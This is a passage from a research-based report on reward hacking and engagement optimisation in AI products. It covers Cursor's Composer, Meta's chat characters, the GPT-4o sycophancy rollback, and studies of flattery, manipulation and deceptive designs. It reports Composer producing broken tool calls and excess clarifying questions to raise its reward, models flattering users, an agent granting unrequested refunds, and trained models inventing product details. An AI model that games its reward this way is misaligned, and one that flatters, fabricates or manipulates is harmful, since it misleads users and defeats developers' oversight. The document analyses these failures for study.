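M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL that the developers allow. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation adds risk without adding to the achievable gain. Because the rule depends on the logarithm of M, adding data helps slowly. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise √(log M) by only about 40%.

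Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the rule over exactly that range, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gains when the labels were perfect, and about 95% to 96% when a third of them were wrong. For the smallest reward model, a formula without the square root fitted about equally well. The team has not tested the rule with human preferences. In practice, a company that has only a modest set of ratings can safely use them to guide only small changes.

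True quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Depending on which answers the errors favour, true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The paper also describes reward hacking through prompts. In a test by Wahi (2026), one change to a prompt raised a score for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model imitated the expected wording, but its precision at identifying defects did not improve.

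### Cursor's coding model

Companies now run this kind of optimisation on paying customers. Cursor's coding model, Composer, reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model by reinforcement learning on live use. Cursor records how people respond to the current version and turns billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) from these interactions into rewards. It then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the new version for serious regressions, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

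Cursor keeps each cycle short so that the feedback comes from almost the same version of the model that it is about to update. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, programmers kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Cursor gives no sample size, duration or margin of error, so outsiders cannot judge how reliable these gains are. The signals are closer to users' goals than sessions per week, because a programmer who asks for a change usually wants to keep it if it works, and can often find out quickly whether it does.

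Even so, Composer learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor's system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these examples never led to a negative reward. Composer therefore began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose, for illustration, that an edit the user keeps scores +1, a rejected edit scores −1, and a broken call scores 0 because the example is discarded. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a broken call scores better than a real attempt. Jackson and colleagues call the broken calls deliberate, but training can produce them without any intention, because it reinforces whatever scores better than average. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken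 calls as negative examples. If they score −1, any attempt with a chance of success scores better on average. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how Cursor discovered the problem.

The other hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question instead. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function until the editing rate stabilised, but does not describe the new formula. A simple penalty on questions could have caused the opposite problem, with Composer guessing what people meant.

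Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes strange habits that its model developed while training in simulated coding sessions. The model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to ignore every tool except the terminal. Cursor monitors training for such behaviour and adds rewards or penalties as needed, including a penalty for leaving to-do lists unfinished, but the model can exploit these added rules too.

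### Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta explicitly targeted engagement when developing the language model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions from its Llama 3.1 model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards. It ran a seven-day A/B test on each of the eight later versions, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

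The tests measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of the test's time periods in which a user engaged at all. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Depth alone would be misleading because it can rise when less active users leave, a loss that only breadth would show. If half of all users send ten messages a week and the other half send two, the average is six. If the second half leave, the average among the remaining users rises to ten.

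A language model cannot train directly on the result of a week-long test, so Meta used reward models as a stand-in. The main one learned from the choices of trained annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Before releasing a version, Meta calculated a win rate, which is how often a reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's. A win rate of 50% means no difference. Meta calculated separate win rates for real users' conversations and for conversations from internal testing.

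Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement. Version 11, for example, raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. Version 12 failed in its A/B test, with breadth practically unchanged at +0.05% and depth down 2.9%. Its win rate on user traffic was 70.7%, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but on internal traffic it was only 43.7%, which means the reward model scored the older version higher more often there.

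Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model scored unreliably. This is the extremal variant, and other figures in the paper make their conclusion plausible. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators' choices between replies in later batches of live chats only 50% to 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Reward models trained on more recent data agreed 63% to 67% of the time on the newest batch in their training data.

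After version 12, Meta decided to keep win rates below 65%, with 60% as the ideal, and to treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed these rules, and engagement rose again. However, the exact ceiling is based on a single failure, and another passage of the paper gives it as 70%. A ceiling would also block a version that really was much better than its predecessor. The gap between the win rates seems a more useful warning, because a real improvement should usually raise both.

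Version 12 also used many emojis, which Nie and colleagues say can make replies seem templated and inauthentic. Emoji use had already risen sharply in version 11, which did very well, so emojis alone probably don't explain the drop. Meta reduced emoji use by changing its instructions to annotators and its mix of data. In a separate experiment, it removed all emojis from the text shown to the reward model so that they could not earn any reward. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation, and past output had already shaped that data.

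Meta also trained models to predict what users would do after a reply, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these two predictors mostly agreed with the main reward model. Nie and colleagues nevertheless judged them unfit for direct optimisation, because people click for reasons other than the quality of the reply:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the answer that follows, so the predictor prefers long answers to questions.
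- They often give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the predictor also favours flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The predictor can therefore get good results by recognising the kind of conversation, without assessing the reply.
- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier messages.

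Because of the first of these biases, a thumbs-up predictor would have led to too few clarifying questions, whereas Cursor's reward led to too many. In both cases, the value assigned to a question depended on the timing of the feedback rather than on how useful the question was to the person. Meta now uses the predictors only as an additional score when choosing the best of several candidate replies as training examples.

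### Whether users expose the cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done, so they object. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training.

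Version 12 of Meta's model supports this argument. The reward model for user traffic gave it much higher scores, but real people engaged less. Programmers can also readily detect bad work, because crashes are hard to overlook. Live use is a better check for such failures than a simulation that leaves out what its designers failed to anticipate.

Cursor's two examples support the argument less well. When Composer broke a tool call, the system discarded the example, so even an angry user could not have lowered the reward. Cursor noticed the excess of questions because it was monitoring the editing rate, which could fall without lowering the reward. Users may well have found the questions annoying, but their annoyance alone did not correct the training. A hack becomes a bug report only if users notice it and react, and the company records their reaction somewhere other than in the faulty reward.

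Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but reward hacking is possible only where the reward does not capture what users want, and in those cases a higher reward does not guarantee a better model.

Users would miss many failures, some of which take expertise to detect. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning and compared its answers to 320 questions before and after training. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. A lawyer might catch the errors, but a client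 would see a longer and more confident answer. If the client's rating were the reward, training would continue in the same direction.

Other failures appear only after the feedback has arrived. Cursor usually gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit contains a security hole that nobody discovers for six months, it still counts as a success because the programmer kept it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, since users will judge a finished result. That should expose more of the mistakes users can see, but not a hidden security hole.

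Very gradual decline is also hard to see. A release every five hours comes to about 33 a week. If each one made the model 0.1% worse in some respect, nobody could tell consecutive versions apart, but the model would be about 3% worse after a week. Cursor's tests before each release offer some protection. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work that also assesses code quality. To catch gradual decline, the tests must cover whatever is getting worse, and Cursor must compare new versions with an old one as well as with the latest.

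Users also cannot report something they never saw, such as an option that a self-confirming loop has hidden from them, and they will not complain about a failure they enjoy or have come to rely on. For example, the worried user who checks his balance twelve times a week would probably call the app helpful.

Meta's correction of version 12 has the same limitation, because Meta judged the correction by engagement. The A/B tests revealed a gap between the reward model and engagement, which the new ceiling reduced, but they could not reveal whether engagement differed from what people wanted from the characters. Meta also monitored things like safety, refusals of harmless requests, preachy replies, and whether characters followed their creators' instructions. None of these measures whether somebody who talks to a character every evening is better off for it. If version 13 had won back its users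 by making them more dependent on it, the published results would still have looked like a recovery.

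## Optimising for user approval

Suppose the budgeting app has a chat assistant, and users can rate its answers with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The woman who is saving for a deposit puts away £300 a month and asks whether she can afford a £900 holiday. The assistant could answer that she has worked hard and deserves a break, or that the trip would delay buying the flat by three months. If she likes the first answer and dislikes the second, an app that learns from her ratings will get worse at helping her save, even though the ratings are sincere and the app records them correctly.

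Satisfaction signals measure approval, meaning how pleased a user is with what the software has just done. Correcting the reward was enough to stop Cursor's model from breaking its tool calls, but a company can measure approval perfectly and still fail its users, because people are sometimes pleased by things that don't serve their goals. The typical result is sycophancy, meaning agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

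A model is sycophantic when it agrees with a user's mistake on a question it would otherwise answer correctly. To identify such cases, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, ask a model each question twice, once on its own and once with a user's wrong belief added. Comparing the answers separates the errors that appear only when the belief is added from those the model makes anyway. As the title states, training a model to sound warmer can increase sycophancy, so even a change of tone can affect accuracy.

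### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, a language model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI explained the update in a short post and then in a longer one on 2 May.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

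A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer three points higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.9 to 0.3. If its share falls to 70%, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 to 0.7. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

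Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests (which run a model on prepared questions) generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague concerns against the good results from the offline and A/B tests, and released the update.

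The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was going wrong. Besides flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's A/B test measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which can improve when a model flatters people. Meta's version 12 had failed its A/B test because engagement didn't follow the reward model's scores. OpenAI's test and new reward signal both drew on users' ratings, so they could share the same error. Users' complaints in words, made after everyone had the update, helped reveal what the ratings had missed.

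OpenAI is the only source for what happened in training. It calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures for how much the ratings or the flattery changed. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, whereas its second attributes it to several changes. The episode is therefore good evidence that an A/B test can favour a sycophantic model, but weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal made the model sycophantic.

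Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It planned to give experts' impressions more weight and to let some users try certain updates early and comment on them. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, but did not explain in either post how it would measure that.

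### How optimisation amplifies flattery

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training a model against a reward model built from human choices. In an idealised version, training changes the probability of each answer according to the rule:

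new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × approval)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. β is the strength of the optimisation. A higher β lets training move the model further from its starting point to increase approval.

Suppose that 30% of the budgeting assistant's answers flatter the user and receive an approval of 0.6, while the other 70% receive 0.5. With β = 10, the advantage of 0.1 multiplies the weight of the flattering answers by exp(1), or 2.72, relative to the others. Their weight becomes 0.3 × 2.72 = 0.82, against 0.70 for the rest, so their share of answers rises from 30% to 54%. With β = 20, the multiplier is exp(2), or 7.39, and their share rises to 76%.

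| β | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flattering answers | 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% | 96% |
| Average approval | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Average approval rises by only 0.07 across the table, while flattery goes from a minority of answers to nearly all of them.

Shapira and colleagues prove that optimising for approval increases flattery exactly when flattering answers have a higher average value of exp(β × approval) than honest ones, where β is the strength of optimisation. When optimisation is weak, this amounts to comparing average approval, but when it is strong, a few very popular answers can decide the result. Suppose 30% of answers are flattering, and that nine tenths of these are clumsy and score 0.4 for approval, while one tenth are charming and score 0.9. Their average is 0.45, below the honest answers' 0.5. With β = 1, the flattering share falls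 slightly, to 29%. With β = 10, it rises to 71%, and almost all of the flattering answers are charming ones. A short trial with weak optimisation could therefore suggest that optimising for approval reduces flattery, when stronger optimisation would increase it.

The effect also depends on how often the model flatters before training. If only 1% of its answers flatter at first, the original advantage of 0.1 raises their share to just 7% with β = 20. Shapira and colleagues note that training has very little flattery to amplify in a model that already answers confidently, whatever the user believes.

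The advantage comes from the people who compare answers. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn choices into scores, a gap of 0.1 means that people choose the flattering answer 52.5% of the time. That is so close to even that anyone reading a sample of the choices would probably miss it. More data would not remove the bias either, although it helped in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Even with the unlimited data that Shapira and colleagues assume, the reward model learns to reward flattery because the raters prefer it.

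To see how common such a bias is, the team added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. They had a model write 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the team used best-of-n sampling, sycophancy increased with the number of candidates on these questions and decreased on the rest. Since corrections scored higher on most questions, the experiment does not support the claim that optimising for approval always produces flattery.

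Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias should be stronger when the person who asked the question rates the answer. Someone who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that repeats it because they think the answer is correct. They have not tested this, but it would matter for adaptive software, where the user nearly always both asks the question and rates the answer.

The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example with fixed scores of 0.6 and 0.5, a penalty of 0.1 keeps the share of flattering answers at 30%. Developers would need a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which beliefs are false. This is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for questions of judgement, such as whether somebody deserves a holiday.

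### How much flattery people prefer

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this bias in three datasets of human choices between AI answers. A language model graded how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved validation. Its grades matched human judgements in about 92% of the cases the team checked.

People preferred the more validating answer somewhat more often than the less validating one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the HH-RLHF collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two answers were most often tied on validation. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example when the user had a fact right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that people teach models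 to flatter because they generally prefer flattery.

That conclusion fits the data, but a weak preference can still have a large effect. Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52.5% in Community Alignment, the same rate as in the worked example. The preference matters most if it extends to claims that are wrong. For mistaken moral claims, or mistaken accounts of a dispute with another person, validation led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users on an open website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The two also contain different mixtures of claims, so the reason for the difference is unclear, but the comparison suggests that the way a company collects approval affects how much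 flattery it rewards.

Companies also use language models instead of people as judges, and the judge's instructions can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for 20 attractive-sounding values. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The team then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on rules that emphasised each value and rules that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the value rules, 36.9% with the opposite rules and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The gap between the value rules and their opposites grew steadily during training. However, the team had picked values likely to cause the problem, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both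 directions.

### Experiments with people seeking advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery harms people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse what they had done or to disapprove of it.

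The table shows the difference in ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, between people who received endorsement and people who received criticism.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

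The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, but one conversation still produced them. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The effect on judgement did not change when the reply sounded warmer or more mechanical, or when people were told that a human had written it, although they trusted the supposed human more.

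Participants also rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher and reported more trust in the AI's competence and integrity. In the live chat, they were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. Many described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". If a company had run these experiments as A/B tests, the flattering version would have won on ratings and probably on return visits.

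The experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues left it out because people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live chat, nobody apart from the participant had judged the real conflict, so some of those who became surer of themselves may have been right. The main measures were intentions that participants reported straight after reading or chatting, not what they did in the following weeks.

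In a separate comparison, the team found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than human advisers did. On 2,000 forum posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by other forum users, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o and others from the same period, so the exact rates may not apply to current products.

### Flattery through memory

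Feedback loops through a model's context can also be driven by user approval. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that stored its past cases and how well each had gone, then consulted them when a new customer wrote. If its records include a refund that earned five stars and a polite refusal that earned two, the agent retrieves both when the next customer complains, and the ratings favour offering a refund. In the simulation, the agent began offering refunds that customers had not requested.

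The change could be abrupt. In a simulation of 100 rounds, the agent granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. A team that had tested only the first 50 rounds might have approved the agent. The customer gains at the company's expense, so the conflict of interests differs from the one in the budgeting app, but the cause is the same. The customer's rating was sincere, but it did not measure whether the refund was justified.

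A description of the user can have a similar effect even if it contains no ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models 3,298 messages designed to invite sycophantic agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message.

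The effect shrank when about 32,000 tokens of science and programming questions separated the profile from the message, with agreement only 2.4 points above the level with no added context. Long conversations that revealed a user's personality also raised agreement a little, even when they came from a different person. Without a profile, the science and programming questions slightly reduced agreement.

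For the budgeting app, such a profile might read "saving for a deposit, finds her bank's warnings patronising". This could help the assistant choose a better tone, but it could also lead it to omit a warning she needs. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The newer experiment makes a broad effect more plausible, but it used synthetic users and messages designed to elicit sycophancy, so its rates do not measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary conversations. Memory also lets software learn which users reward flattery and flatter only them, in which case the average level of flattery across all users could look harmless.

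### The defence of approval signals

User ratings can reveal real faults. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI still described thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If the budgeting assistant adds up a month's spending incorrectly, the user may notice at once, and a thumbs-down would reveal the mistake more clearly than any measure of sessions. Meta's finding that a thumbs-up predictor favours flattery is a reason to correct for that bias rather than discard the ratings, which also contain users' complaints.

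Many people also recognise and dislike flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Some users tested the chatbot with deliberately bad business ideas, or asked about their own work while pretending to be somebody else. Others compared its answers with those of rival models, or gave it instructions designed to make it more critical. The researchers searched for words related to flattery, so they found people who had noticed it. Other people don't notice it, as the participants who called a flattering model objective show.

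The objection that ignoring approval is paternalistic is harder to answer. A company that overrides its users' ratings has to decide for them which praise is undeserved and which comfort is harmful. Noshin and colleagues found that some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation deliberately sought affirmation, and argue that removing it entirely may be a mistake. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 people in the United States who already used chatbots for emotional support, eight of whom kept a diary for four weeks. The participants valued having somewhere to talk at any hour without being judged or burdening their friends. One had given up therapy because of the cost.

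Some of the same people reported dependence and one-sided validation, and kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks. Their approval was sincere, but it partly reflected the lack of anything better. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests that a company should be careful about treating continued use as consent to everything the product does, and about taking away support that people cannot replace.

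Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a compromise: letting users choose a mode that aims at their long-term well-being. Users could ask the assistant to carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. The assistant would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. The woman saving for a deposit could ask to be challenged about large purchases, hear that the holiday would delay the deposit by three months, and book it anyway. The company would then be applying her stated goal instead of its view of how she should live.

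Anderson and colleagues would judge such a mode by later outcomes, such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. A rating given six months after the holiday would still be the user's own judgement, so the proposal mainly changes when the company asks. Later answers are also rarer and harder to connect to one piece of advice. The proposal is untested, and people would have to choose the more critical assistant themselves. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were more willing to return to the assistant that had told them they were right.

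## Steering users' choices and changing their preferences

A flattering assistant gives people something they already like. Software can also raise its feedback signal by steering what people do now or by changing what they will want later.

The budgeting app persuades a user when it tells her that her credit card costs £40 a month in interest and suggests paying it off. She can check the figure and may disagree. The app manipulates her if it gets a response by deceiving her or exploiting a weakness, for example by falsely warning that her savings plan will lapse unless she opens the app today. A preference shift is a change in what she wants that the app has caused. After a year of daily visits, she may care as much about keeping up her streak as about the deposit on her flat.

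Software can manipulate people without changing what they want, for example by hiding the "unsubscribe" button. Preferences can also change without manipulation, as when a good argument persuades someone. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from preference manipulation.

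Usage data rarely show which of these has happened. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines chatbots that use emotional tactics to keep people talking when they try to say goodbye. It tests whether people stay out of enjoyment, curiosity, guilt or anger, because staying for pleasure may not be a sign of coercion. Someone who stays to tell the chatbot off also sends more messages, so their anger would look like success in a log. But people can enjoy a feed and still wish they had left sooner, so enjoyment is not a complete test.

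### Deceptive designs written by language models

A deceptive design, or dark pattern, tricks people into actions that benefit a company at their expense. The term originally referred to screen designs, and *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) extends it to strategies a chatbot uses in conversation.

*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models produce deceptive screens. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) wrote 15 components of an online shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a page for cancelling a membership. Each model wrote each component six times under each of three sets of instructions, which gave 1,080 components in total. One set listed business aims, including more sales, more time on the site and more returning visitors. Another listed principles of usable design, and the third listed neither. Trained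 annotators compared every component with a published catalogue of deceptive patterns and counted a pattern only if at least two of them agreed.

At least one deceptive pattern appeared in 55.8% of the components, and two or more appeared in 30.6%. When the instructions included neither business aims nor usability principles, 52.5% of components contained at least one. Adding business aims raised this share by 15.8 percentage points, while adding usability principles lowered it by 5.8 points. Deceptive patterns appeared in all 72 banners advertising deals, 82% of the cancellation pages and 5.6% of the search panels. Some cancellation pages had a button to pause the membership but no button to end it.

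The overall rate depends on a broad definition. About a fifth of the 1,061 instances were colours that encouraged an action, such as a bright red button, which many people would consider ordinary emphasis. Another 114 involved missing information, often a privacy notice that a complete website might show elsewhere. The annotators also used the models' explanations of when a component would appear, so some of the patterns were only in the explanations, not in the code. No shoppers took part, so the study cannot show how many people the designs would mislead.

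It also leaves open whether models deceive more often than human designers. Chen and colleagues compared their results with an earlier survey of about 11,000 shopping sites, but they compared only the mix of patterns, not how often they appeared. Social pressure, such as warnings of low stock, made up 91% of the instances on the human-made sites and 14% of those from the models. The models relied more on visual steering.

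The effect of the business aims is stronger evidence, because the models and the shop components were the same in each condition. Instructing the models to bring in more sales and visitors made deceptive designs more common, even though the models had no information about what shoppers did. Adaptive software can also select designs by how users respond. If the budgeting app writes its own screens to raise sessions, some of the candidates will probably be deceptive, and the app will keep those that raise sessions in an A/B test.

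### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this kind of selection by training language models on the choices of a simulated audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, politician or article, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them chose. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the comments.

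The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new cases per task, and GPT-4o flagged false or harmful content. The table shows the results with text feedback, where a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
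| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content increased in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The audience saw only the pitches and could not check them, so a false detail that made a pitch more appealing also made it more likely to win.

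The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, deception rose by 5.7%. The 6.3% is the number of percentage points by which the win rate exceeded 50%, not an increase in actual sales. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches among 1,024. The number of false social media posts by Qwen rose much more, from about 17 to 49.

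El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by facts such as age and income instead of by biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again increased on average, but false election claims did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The gain in appeal carried over to real people, at least for sales. Participants chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

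Training on an audience's choices can therefore make a model less truthful, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the task and the audience. El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to penalise some fabrications. A user of the budgeting app could catch a false account balance by checking with her bank, but she would have much more trouble checking a claim that most people her age have saved twice as much as she has.

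### An argument that adaptive systems will change what people want

In these experiments, the audience made different choices but kept the same tastes. A further argument concludes that an adaptive system will tend to change what its users want:

1. The system optimises a signal over time.
2. What it shows people affects what they later want.
3. Some of these changes in wants raise the signal.
4. The optimiser can find the outputs that cause them.

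Companies optimise signals from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained partly to earn the "Love" reactions that Meta AI users can add to replies, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. But a reaction to one reply is an immediate signal, and the argument depends on a system having a longer horizon, meaning the period over which it adds up the signal. Carroll, Foote and colleagues mention in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that YouTube explored longer horizons, partly because systems that optimised only for the next click favoured clickbait.

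The evidence on whether software changes what people later want is mixed. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, about personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. According to the paper's full title, AI emotional support shifted preferences even when people had not chosen it. The trial compared topics of conversation and had no group that went without a chatbot.

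In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the study ended, 14 people reported that they had carried on with the chatbot and 40 with the word games. Of these, 6 were still using the chatbot and 26 were still playing. Daily use of a chatbot therefore does not always create a strong habit, and word games may create a stronger one. However, these figures are self-reported, and people can continue with something for reasons other than a change in what they want.

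Two hypothetical policies for the budgeting app show how changing what users want can raise the signal. The steady policy produces five sessions per user every week. The investing policy produces three a week for the first two weeks, but it changes users so that they open the app eight times a week after that.

| Total sessions after | 1 week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks | 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
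| Steady policy | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 |
| Investing policy | 3 | 6 | 14 | 22 | 70 |

A system with a one-week horizon picks the steady policy, and one with a ten-week horizon picks the investing policy. The ranking of the two policies changes in the fourth week. The investing policy could produce the same session counts in two different ways. It might spend its first two weeks teaching users to plan a monthly budget, after which they want to check their progress. Or it might show them alarming comparisons with other people's finances, which drive some users away at first and leave the rest uneasy unless they check.

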